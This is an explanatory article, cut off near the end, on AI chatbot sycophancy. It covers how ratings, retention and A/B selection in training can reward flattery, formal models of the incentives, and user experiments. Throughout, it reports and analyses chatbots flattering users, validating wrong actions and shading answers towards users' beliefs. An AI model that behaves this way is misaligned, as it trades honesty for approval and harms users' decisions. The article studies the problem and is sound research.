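# Engagement metrics and sycophancy: how AI companies weigh what users like against honest answers

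## Sycophancy, user feedback and the numbers companies track

Companies that make AI chatbots collect ratings, record which of two answers users choose and count how many people come back. They use some of this evidence to train the next version or to decide whether to release it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. People sometimes reward flattery, so a company that follows its users' reactions closely may end up with a more sycophantic product. How often this happens and how much companies mind are disputed.

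Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan to leave her job and sell handmade candles by subscription. The plan assumes 2,000 subscribers within three months and sets aside no money for advertising. An honest answer would be that nothing supports the subscriber figure and that she should try a market stall before she resigns. A sycophantic answer would praise the plan and her courage and suggest names for the shop. The praise may well earn the thumbs up, but the warning is more likely to help her make a good decision. It is harder to guess which answer would bring her back next week, because she might return for more encouragement or because the warning saved her a year's salary.

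### What counts as sycophancy

In everyday use, "sycophancy" implies a motive. The dictionary definitions gathered for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describe a sycophant as someone who flatters the powerful to get something from them. AI researchers mostly leave out the motive, because they cannot observe it, and look for a pattern in a model's answers.

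If the candle-maker's arithmetic is right, a chatbot should tell her so, and that agreement isn't sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing what users claim, prefer or believe about themselves when the situation calls for pushback. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an exact definition for questions of fact. If c is the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer, agreement is sycophantic when y = c, c ≠ y*, and the model gives y* when someone asks the question neutrally. The last condition excludes errors the model would also make in answer to a neutral question.

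A chatbot can also be right to change its mind, for example if the candle-maker produces a signed order from a hotel chain. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) attributes sycophancy to models giving a user's bare assertion more weight than the evidence for it deserves. The researchers gave several models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, which was correct in half the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rate rose to only 27% for Opus but to 98% for Sonnet. A model can therefore get a low sycophancy score by rarely changing its answers, as well as by judging suggestions well.

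Common measures of sycophancy can also mistake warmth and politeness for flattery. A chatbot can tell a user that it understands why she likes a poem and still say that the poem has serious flaws. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and told a model to make the comments more considerate without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as markedly more sycophantic on common measures. In a separate experiment, 200 people rated considerate rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, but rewrites of model-written answers only 0.13 points higher. A test that treats a preference for kinder criticism as a preference for flattery will exaggerate how much flattery people want.

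Personalisation means fitting an answer to a particular user's goals, knowledge or language. It can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't have to. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about seven percentage points across 14 models.

Specialists disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem, but their ratings of 24 specific behaviours diverged widely. Most counted switching from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure as sycophancy, but they were split over softened criticism and a deferential tone. Benchmark results also depend on which behaviours are measured. SycEval, which measures whether models give way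 to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least. A company can therefore truthfully report a reduction on one of these tests without changing the behaviour that the other measures.

Many tests also collect no feedback from users. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed five common methods, such as asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, and found no study in their sample that measured how people perceive sycophantic behaviour. Rehani and colleagues built a scale that does measure it. Their participants read conversations between a chatbot and someone else, and their ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement.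 Participants were more willing to use the chatbot if they saw more excitement and less willing if they saw more obsequiousness, while uncritical agreement made almost no difference. However, flattery may look different to the person receiving it than it did to these onlookers.

### How a chatbot is made, and where users come in

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The network learns language and gains a good deal of knowledge but doesn't develop a settled way of answering. This stage requires no human ratings.

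The company next uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate good answers. People or existing models write these answers, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's detailed public account of how it updates its chatbot. User signals are data from ordinary use, such as thumbs up or down, choices between two answers, or continuing to chat. They can influence this stage if the company picks its examples from conversations that users liked.

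Training by imitation has limits, and people cannot grade millions of practice answers by hand. Companies therefore commonly train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. It learns from comparisons in which someone sees two answers to the same request and picks one. Paid workers made these choices for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, members of the public vote between answers that usually come from different models. A company can also use its own customers' choices and ratings.

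In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores rest on human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters a great deal because signals can favour different answers. For the candle plan, a signal for accuracy would favour the warning, while one built from users' thumbs ratings might favour the praise. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had added a signal based on thumbs ratings, and withdrew the update within days as too sycophantic.

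Before release, staff try out the candidate model and the company runs offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model without exposing customers to it. User behaviour can shape even these tests. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, describes a classifier trained on past conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. The researchers run it on a candidate's answers to 4,832 fixed cases and combine its score with other information, including whether the candidate belongs to a more capable tier of models than the current one. They use this to forecast how the candidate will affect engagement, meaning how much people use the product. The forecasts helped the team choose among training checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) and adjust system prompts, the standing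 instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation.

The company then runs an A/B test, giving randomly chosen users either the new version or the old one and comparing their behaviour. In the programme that Li and colleagues describe, each measurement takes seven days. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side responses, and patterns of use. If the company is satisfied with the results, it releases the model to everyone, and the conversations that follow provide material for the next round.

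Li and colleagues use their engagement score to pick among candidates, not to train the chatbot. The pressure towards engagement is weaker than in reinforcement learning because the score doesn't change any individual model. But a company that repeatedly picks the more engaging candidate will still drift towards whatever brings its users back.

### What each metric counts and misses

Daily and weekly active users are the numbers of distinct people who use a product in a day or a week. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who talks to the chatbot all night. Some companies use a narrower definition. *SkillChain* (2026), a paper on a shopping assistant, counts only people who do something in a session, such as clicking a product or asking a follow-up question. Neither count measures whether the product helped the person.

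Retention is the share of users who come back after a set period. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a chat system for sports data, measures seven-day retention as the share who return exactly seven days after their first active day. This rose to 2.39 times its earlier level after an upgrade, but the comparison was between July and October, and interest in sport changes with the season. An A/B test would have ruled out a seasonal effect, but it would not have shown why people returned. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that the product is useful, though users could also return out of habit or because they like being praised.

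Time spent is ambiguous in a different way, because a good answer can end a conversation. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign of success. Long conversations can also be bad ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. The logs came from people with unusually intense use, and the correlation does not establish that romance prolonged the chats. But a company that measured success in minutes or messages would have counted those conversations as successes.

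Win rate is how often judges prefer one model's answer to another's in side-by-side comparisons. The judge usually decides before anyone has acted on the advice, and a model can win with a poor answer if the other is worse. Win rate is also an unreliable guide to engagement. Li and colleagues checked how well several offline evaluators predicted A/B test results on a shared set of 157 comparisons, using a score that penalises both false alarms and missed effects. Two evaluators based on win rates scored about 46 out of 100, while the engagement forecast scored 72. The win-rate figures are approximate because the team read them off screenshots. Still, the gap is a reason to treat whether users chose an answer and whether they came back as separate evidence.

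The thumbs-up rate is the share of ratings that are positive. It leaves out everyone who did not rate, and it records a first impression. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that people's evaluations of models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgements over to the chatbot or act against their own values. Conversations where that potential was moderate or severe had a thumbs-up rate above the baseline. Users may have been rewarding validation, though the researchers also allow that many people simply want to defer.

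### What people choose and what they want

All these measures assume that people's choices show what they want. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what a person's choices and behaviour suggest they want. A considered preference is what the person says they want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the difference with a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host infers that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that too but goes home wishing they had eaten less, so the host misjudged what the guest wanted despite observing their behaviour correctly.

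Sharma and colleagues found real cases of this kind in the Claude data. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of people acting against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, but they consider this a lower bound because people seldom return to a chatbot to report a regret. Considered preferences are also imperfect evidence. People may say they want blunt honesty because it sounds admirable. And when a chatbot had confirmed users' false beliefs, most of those users kept believing them, so they would have said they were satisfied if asked.

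### Three separate claims

People debating engagement and sycophancy in public often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that users prefer sycophantic answers, that training on user signals makes models sycophantic, and that companies knowingly accept sycophancy to grow.

In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 74.5% of specialists agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. Records of people's actual choices give this view only modest support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims,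 the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment, so whether people prefer agreeable answers depends heavily on who is choosing and what the researchers ask them to judge.

Even more of the experts (88.7%) supported the claim about training, naming RLHF or similar preference training as the main cause of sycophancy. This claim could be true whether or not the claim about users is. Training can amplify a small bias in the ratings, and other reward signals can limit the effect of a large one. Sycophancy can also arise with no user involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an automated judge instructed to stress values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one whose judge was instructed to play those values down.

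Experiments on users or models cannot settle whether companies knowingly accept sycophancy. A company may produce a flattering chatbot because it never tested for flattery. Showing that it knew would require evidence of what staff measured, what they concluded and what they released anyway. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists such questions to put to companies, including whether they have studied the effects of sycophantic answers on children, and whether notes, correspondence or presentations to staff record the results.

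## Why training on approval can reward flattery

One reason to think that training on user signals makes models sycophantic is that even a mild preference for flattery among raters can be enough. Reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot towards whichever answer scores highest, rather than reproducing the split of opinion among the raters.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose raters compare two answers to the candle-maker, one praising her plan and one warning her about it, and 60% choose the praise. Companies commonly turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links the chance of one option beating another to the difference between their scores. If the praise scores r₁ and the warning r₀, then

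P(raters prefer praise) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀)).

Rearranging gives r₁ − r₀ = ln(P / (1 − P)). If P is 0.6, the praise scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. So far, the reward model's scores only reflect what the raters preferred.

The company then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward. It usually also penalises the chatbot for straying from a reference model, normally the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning, because a chatbot that chases reward freely can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Training therefore aims to maximise

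average reward − β × KL divergence.

KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for different answers have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. A high β keeps the chatbot close to the reference model, while a low β allows larger changes that increase reward. At the optimal tradeoff between reward and the penalty, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β).

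If the reference model gives praise and warnings equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of praise become e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The chatbot then praises the plan about 98% of the time, although four in ten raters wanted the warning. The table shows the share of praise for other values, assuming the same even split in the reference model.

| Raters who prefer praise | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
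|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

A value of β means little on its own, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The result also depends on how often the reference model flattered users. If it had praised such plans only 1% of the time, the same training that produced 98% would have produced about 37%, and if it had praised them 0.1% of the time, about 5%. A model that almost never flatters before this stage is therefore much harder to train into flattery.

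### When the reward favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when, across the answers the starting model might give, agreement is positively correlated with e^(reward/β). (They use β for the inverse quantity, so the 0.1 above would be 10 in their notation.) Under light training, agreement grows if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under heavy training, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards largely determine the result, which can reverse its direction.

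A flattering answer can win most comparisons against corrections and still earn less reward than the average correction. Suppose it beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, very clear correction 99% of the time. If each correction comes up equally often, the flattering answer wins 54% of all comparisons. But Bradley-Terry scores depend on log-odds, and the one lopsided loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, so the average correction scores slightly higher. Training would push the chatbot towards the very clear correction. How well a model can phrase an unwelcome answer may therefore matter as much as how many raters like agreement.

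Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with the reward models. Agreeing responses earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model draft several answers to each question and return the one with the highest reward. Drafting more answers made the final one more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy on most such questions while increasing it on a large minority.

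The proofs assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. Actual training has neither, so the 98% in the candle example is a limit that a company may never reach. The experiment also used responses that a model was instructed to write, half of them agreeing, which is not the mix a chatbot would produce by itself.

Who rates the answers may also matter. Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the asker's false belief. The second cause should be strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, as when a customer clicks thumbs up. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' judgements, but they did not test this.

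### Mixing approval with other rewards

Some invented scores for the candle plan show how much the weights matter when a company combines approval with other signals. The honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.60 for approval, while the flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.85 for approval. If the company gives quality a weight of Q and approval a weight of A and adds the results, the flattering answer wins when

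0.5Q + 0.85A > 0.8Q + 0.60A.

This simplifies to 0.25A > 0.30Q, so the flattering answer scores higher when approval's weight is more than 1.2 times quality's. If the two weights add up to 100%, the threshold for approval's weight is just under 55%.

A company can cross that line without anyone deciding to value flattery. An engineer might add a second signal that also reflects what users like, or rescale the approval scores to cover a wider range. Doubling the spread would lower the threshold from 1.2 to 0.6. If training is strong, small changes near the threshold have large effects. For example, if the honest and flattering answers start out equally likely and β is 0.01, raising approval's weight from 50% to 60% would cut the honest answer's share from about 92% to about 5%.

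The threshold is the honest answer's lead on quality divided by the flattering answer's lead on approval. A better measure of quality therefore makes the honest answer more likely to win, even if the weights stay the same. If the quality grader noticed that the subscriber figure was unsupported and gave the flattering answer 0.3, approval would need twice the weight of quality for that answer to win. The weights affect which answer wins only when users prefer the worse one.

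### Choosing models by retention

A company that releases a candidate model only if it raises retention in an A/B test is optimising for retention, even if no retention data enters training. The candidates will differ in unplanned ways, since a change meant to improve coding can also alter the chatbot's tone, and the test filters those differences too. This works like a crude form of reinforcement learning in which an update earns a reward of 1 if retention rises and 0 if it does not, and the company keeps only the updates that earn 1.

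Each test supplies just one yes-or-no decision, so the pressure from any single release is slight, but it can build up. A company might pick, at every release, whichever of four candidates has the best retention. If flattery and retention both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2 across the candidates, flattery rises by about 0.2 standard deviations per release. After ten releases, the total rise is about two standard deviations, provided that each batch builds on the previous winner and varies as much as the first. With a correlation of −0.2, flattery would fall by the same amount.

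Whether the correlation is positive or negative depends largely on what users can find out before the test ends. A programmer learns within minutes whether a piece of code runs, so a model that writes bad code and praises the programmer should lose users quickly. The candle-maker cannot learn within a seven-day test whether 2,000 people will subscribe within three months. Selection by retention should therefore favour helpfulness when errors show up early, users can easily switch to something better, and the candidates differ more in skill than in manner. Flattery is more likely to succeed in personal advice, where the results arrive late or never become clear. A company can also rule out candidates that fail a sycophancy test, however many users they bring back, and use retention only to choose among those that pass.

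### When behaviour is a poor guide to preferences

The previous examples don't explain why people might keep using something that does them little good. Kleinberg and colleagues modelled this mathematically, using a platform that is run solely to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users, not from greed.

In the model, each user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a reflective side, called system 2, whose judgement counts as what the user really wants. The user works through a stream of items such as posts or videos. After each item, system 1 reaches for the next one with probability p, regardless of what system 2 thinks. The researchers call this pull "moreishness", as with potato chips. System 2 stays interested after each item with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, and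 afterwards it is worth nothing. Each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W from each item. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 carries on for an average of p/(1 − p) further items, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases together gives

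session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The platform can measure the first quantity but not the second. The next table applies the formulas to illustrative values, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | Average session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0, q = 0.75) | 4 items | 2.0 |
| More moreish (p = 0.5, q = 0.75) | 5 items | 1.0 |
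| Interesting for longer (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 5 items | 2.5 |

Both changes lengthen the session by a quarter, but one halves the benefit to the user and the other increases it. An A/B test that measured only session length would show the same result for both. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions grow to six items and the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point, the user decides, using system 2, not to visit at all, and engagement collapses without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who quit social media "cold turkey" after using it heavily.

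Moreishness is not always harmful, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If each item's value rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p, the benefit in this example rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.84 and sessions last more than nine items. This is a simple case of overoptimisation, which means pushing a measured score so far that what it was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. Early experiments would correctly show that more engagement meant happier users, but the company could wrongly assume that this would continue.

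In a chatbot, praise that tempts someone to send one more message would raise p, while a tutor who keeps a subject interesting would raise q. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to visit, which is a reason to trust retention more than session length. But that side must be able to predict what a visit will be worth. If a candle-maker believes the chatbot's praise, she overrates the advice she received and may come back for that reason, even after calm reflection. The model also leaves out addiction in the strict sense, in which past use changes how much a person enjoys later use.

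Users might try to correct the platform's mistake themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies users whose reflective side commits to a pattern of engagement, which the platform observes and responds to. A chatbot user could do something similar by consistently giving flattering answers low ratings. This takes self-control, and it works only if the company can detect the pattern and adapts to it.

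### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

In all these mechanisms, agreeable answers bring a direct reward, such as a better rating or another visit. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that a company can benefit from sycophancy even without such a reward. In their model, a company advertises its chatbot's accuracy in, say, graduate mathematics. A user with a question about her business cannot tell whether the chatbot is equally reliable there. The company knows that the chatbot is less reliable on such questions, and wants its answers to look as if they came from one as good as advertised.

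The model at first predicts that such a company will have its chatbot depart from the user's beliefs rather than confirm them. A source with strong evidence relies on it, so its estimates can be far from what the user expected, while a source with weak evidence should stay closer to the common starting point. Bold answers are therefore a sign of reliability, and a weaker chatbot can look stronger by exaggerating.

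Suppose the candle-maker expects 2,000 subscribers and the chatbot's best estimate is 1,500. In Cheng and Reshidi's main numerical illustration, a company whose users never check answers does best by multiplying the gap between the two numbers by about 1.8, so the chatbot would answer 1,100. If users check a quarter of all answers, regardless of their content, the factor drops to 1.19 and the chatbot would answer about 1,400. Even if users check everything, the factor is about 1.06. Checks discourage exaggeration because they reveal how far an answer is from the truth, but they never remove the incentive entirely.

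The direction can reverse when users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. A check tends to hurt the weaker model even if it answers honestly, because its honest answers are farther from the truth than the advertised model's would be. The company therefore gains by moving answers towards what users expect, since users check those less often. In the same illustration, suppose the chance of a check is zero for an answer that matches the user's belief and rises towards 25% for a very surprising one. The company's best policy is now to shade about 85% of the chatbot's assessments towards what the user already thinks, and to exaggerate only the most surprising ones. The candle-maker might hear a figure between 1,500 and 2,000.

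This result holds only if users' checking increases steeply enough as answers become more surprising, or if the advertised reliability is high enough. Sycophancy fades as the chatbot's reliability on a topic approaches what the company advertises. It also fades when the chatbot knows almost nothing about the topic, because its honest answers are then so close to the user's belief that it must spread them out to look informed. Sycophancy should therefore vary by topic, which researchers could test.

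The assumptions about information are demanding. The company must know how reliable its model is on each topic and fix in advance how the model turns its assessments into answers. Users must know that policy and update their beliefs correctly, and the company must care only about appearing reliable. The result also depends on the form of the question. Cheng and Reshidi contrast it with an older model by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, in which a source names one of two possible states of the world. In that model, agreeing with what people already expect makes a source look better informed, so a source concerned about its reputation conforms.

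There is no evidence yet that any company follows such a policy. If the incentive does operate, removing thumbs ratings from training would not eliminate it. Persuading users to check every answer equally often would not eliminate it either, because the company would then gain by exaggerating.

### Whether competition would help

Competition might correct sycophancy because users who get bad advice can go elsewhere, or worsen it if companies that tell users unwelcome truths lose them to more flattering rivals. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) leans towards the second view, arguing that developers have little incentive to curb behaviour that drives engagement. Formal models can support either conclusion, depending on their assumptions about users and about companies' biases.

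The most hopeful result comes from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025). In its example, a doctor evaluates chatbots from several drug companies and then uses the best one. Each company wants patients to get better but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs. No single chatbot has the doctor's goals, but the commercial biases differ and cancel out on average. The result requires that some weighted combination of the companies' goals, with no negative weights, comes close to the doctor's. The researchers proved that in equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing only its own chatbot's policy, the doctor does nearly as well as with a chatbot that fully shared her goals. If she were doing much worse, at least one company would gain by offering her a better chatbot and winning her over.

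Sycophancy fits this condition badly. Drug companies favour different drugs, but chatbot companies may all profit from users who keep talking or keep paying. If flattery keeps them doing so, every provider is biased in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove the bias. The theorem's guarantee then no longer applies, though the theorem does not imply that competition makes matters worse.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) later extended this work to many users with different goals in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. They found that a similar guarantee holds for every user if providers can tailor their chatbots to each person, but it can fail if each provider must offer everyone the same chatbot. In their counterexample, each of two providers would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. A single public chatbot informs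 both users or neither, so both providers reveal nothing. With personalisation, a provider can improve what it offers one user without affecting the rest. The result concerns what providers would do in equilibrium and is compatible with the finding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that adding user profiles made existing models agree inappropriately more often.

Collina and colleagues also tested their conditions on opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Combinations of models approximated the groups' views well, and adding more models improved the match. But we can learn little from a model's survey answers about what its maker earns from engagement, so the test cannot establish that commercial biases cancel out.

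Both theorems also assume that users can work out which chatbot serves them best. That is a strong assumption here, since a sycophantic chatbot can leave people with too high an opinion of its advice. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) models what can happen without this assumption when competing platforms report how relevant their own suggestions are. If nobody assesses the credibility of those reports, inflating them can be an equilibrium and can eliminate the benefit of comparing platforms. For chatbots, a credibility check might be an independent test or a record of how past advice turned out.

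Competition does even less for honesty if people enjoy agreement. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assumed that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to please them. In their model, when readers share a belief, competition lowers prices but doesn't remove the slant. When readers disagree, newspapers divide the market and slant towards the extremes, though someone who read all of them could still get an unbiased picture. That safeguard looks weaker for chatbots because a chatbot can adapt its answers to each user's views, whereas a newspaper prints one version for all its readers. A user who consults three chatbots may find that all three favour the view she already holds.

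Competition for attention can reduce quality. *Addictive Platforms* (2022) models platforms that can make their services more addictive, which lowers the benefit of joining but increases the pull to spend more time there. When attention is scarce, more competition leads platforms to raise addictiveness to take time from their rivals. This result depends on platforms profiting from attention, so it applies less to a company whose income does not grow with the time people spend on its service.

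More choice can also leave users worse off when no flattery is involved. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) give an example with two platforms and two equally large groups of users. Each group correctly chooses the platform that suits it best. When a new model appears that is strong enough for both platforms to adopt, average user welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84 because the platforms no longer offer different models. The loss is small, but it shows that competition does not always produce the best available outcome, even when users are well informed.

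Theory therefore gives no general reason to expect the market to remove sycophancy. Competition helps most where users can judge advice by its results and where companies' biases differ. Theory also does not imply that flattery will keep increasing indefinitely, since companies that compete for users have no reason to flatter them more than they like. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no demand for more flattery than a baseline model already supplied.

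## Experiments on whether users prefer flattering models

Other experiments have found that people do prefer the more flattering of two chatbots. The results probably differ because the experiments compared different pairs of chatbots. Some compared a validating chatbot with one that told users they were wrong, whereas *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared an ordinary chatbot with an even more flattering one.

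### Validation compared with criticism

Chatbots often side with people who describe a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed these actions 49% more often than humans did.

That average combines three sets of prompts. The first contains 3,027 requests for general advice, which professional columnists or Reddit users had also answered. The humans endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The second contains 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by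 design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The third contains potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

For general advice and harmful actions, the percentages leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user did. This left the median model with only 885 usable answers to the 3,027 requests for advice. The researchers report that other ways of counting produce the same pattern. They ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models that companies have since replaced.

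Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US. They preregistered all three, committing to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

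In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to the 2025 preprint, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The table shows how much validation changed people's answers, compared with criticism, on seven-point scales.

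| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Validation left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who received validation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism. Yet people rated the validating replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted their source 6–9% more. In the live chats, they said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

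On average, users of the critical chatbot were still somewhat willing to return, even though it had just treated them as morally in the wrong. If a gain of 0.61 points amounts to 13%, they must have rated their willingness at about 4.7 out of 7, which is above the midpoint of the scale.

None of these experiments included a neutral reply, because the researchers found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the critical chatbot also had to find fault with every user, including any who had behaved well. Some participants may therefore have preferred validation because it was more accurate. In a similar experiment, the candle-maker would have heard either praise for her plan or a verdict that it was irresponsible, but not a kind suggestion to try a market stall.

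Experiments on political arguments gave a similar result. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four divisive topics. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control and questioned another's. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

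People consistently preferred the validating chatbots to the challenging ones and chose to talk to them when they could. Validating chatbots also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy relative to the average person's. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that validation made political attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while challenge made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

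To separate the effects of validation from those of selective facts, Rathje and colleagues also had some chatbots validate or challenge people with facts and others do so without any. One-sided facts accounted for the rise in extremity, and validation accounted for people's enjoyment. This suggests that a chatbot could warmly acknowledge a user's concerns, present evidence on both sides and still be pleasant to use. The experiment did not test a chatbot that combined validation with balanced facts, so this remains a guess.

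### Adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot

A company considering a new version of a chatbot will usually compare it with the current one, which is unlikely to condemn users. Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment closer to that comparison. In March 2026, about 1,500 US adults each completed ten tasks from a pool of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill, sharing $3 with a stranger and deciding what to pay for two bags of coffee. Many tasks paid a bonus that depended on the participant's decision.

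For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, then made a decision. Each person did this under three conditions: without a chat, after talking to a baseline chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and after talking to a more sycophantic chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions as the baseline, plus one to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

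The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic, about as much as the average of 102 other models the researchers checked, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the participant was leaning. The added instruction raised this share to 77% and made the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 tasks.

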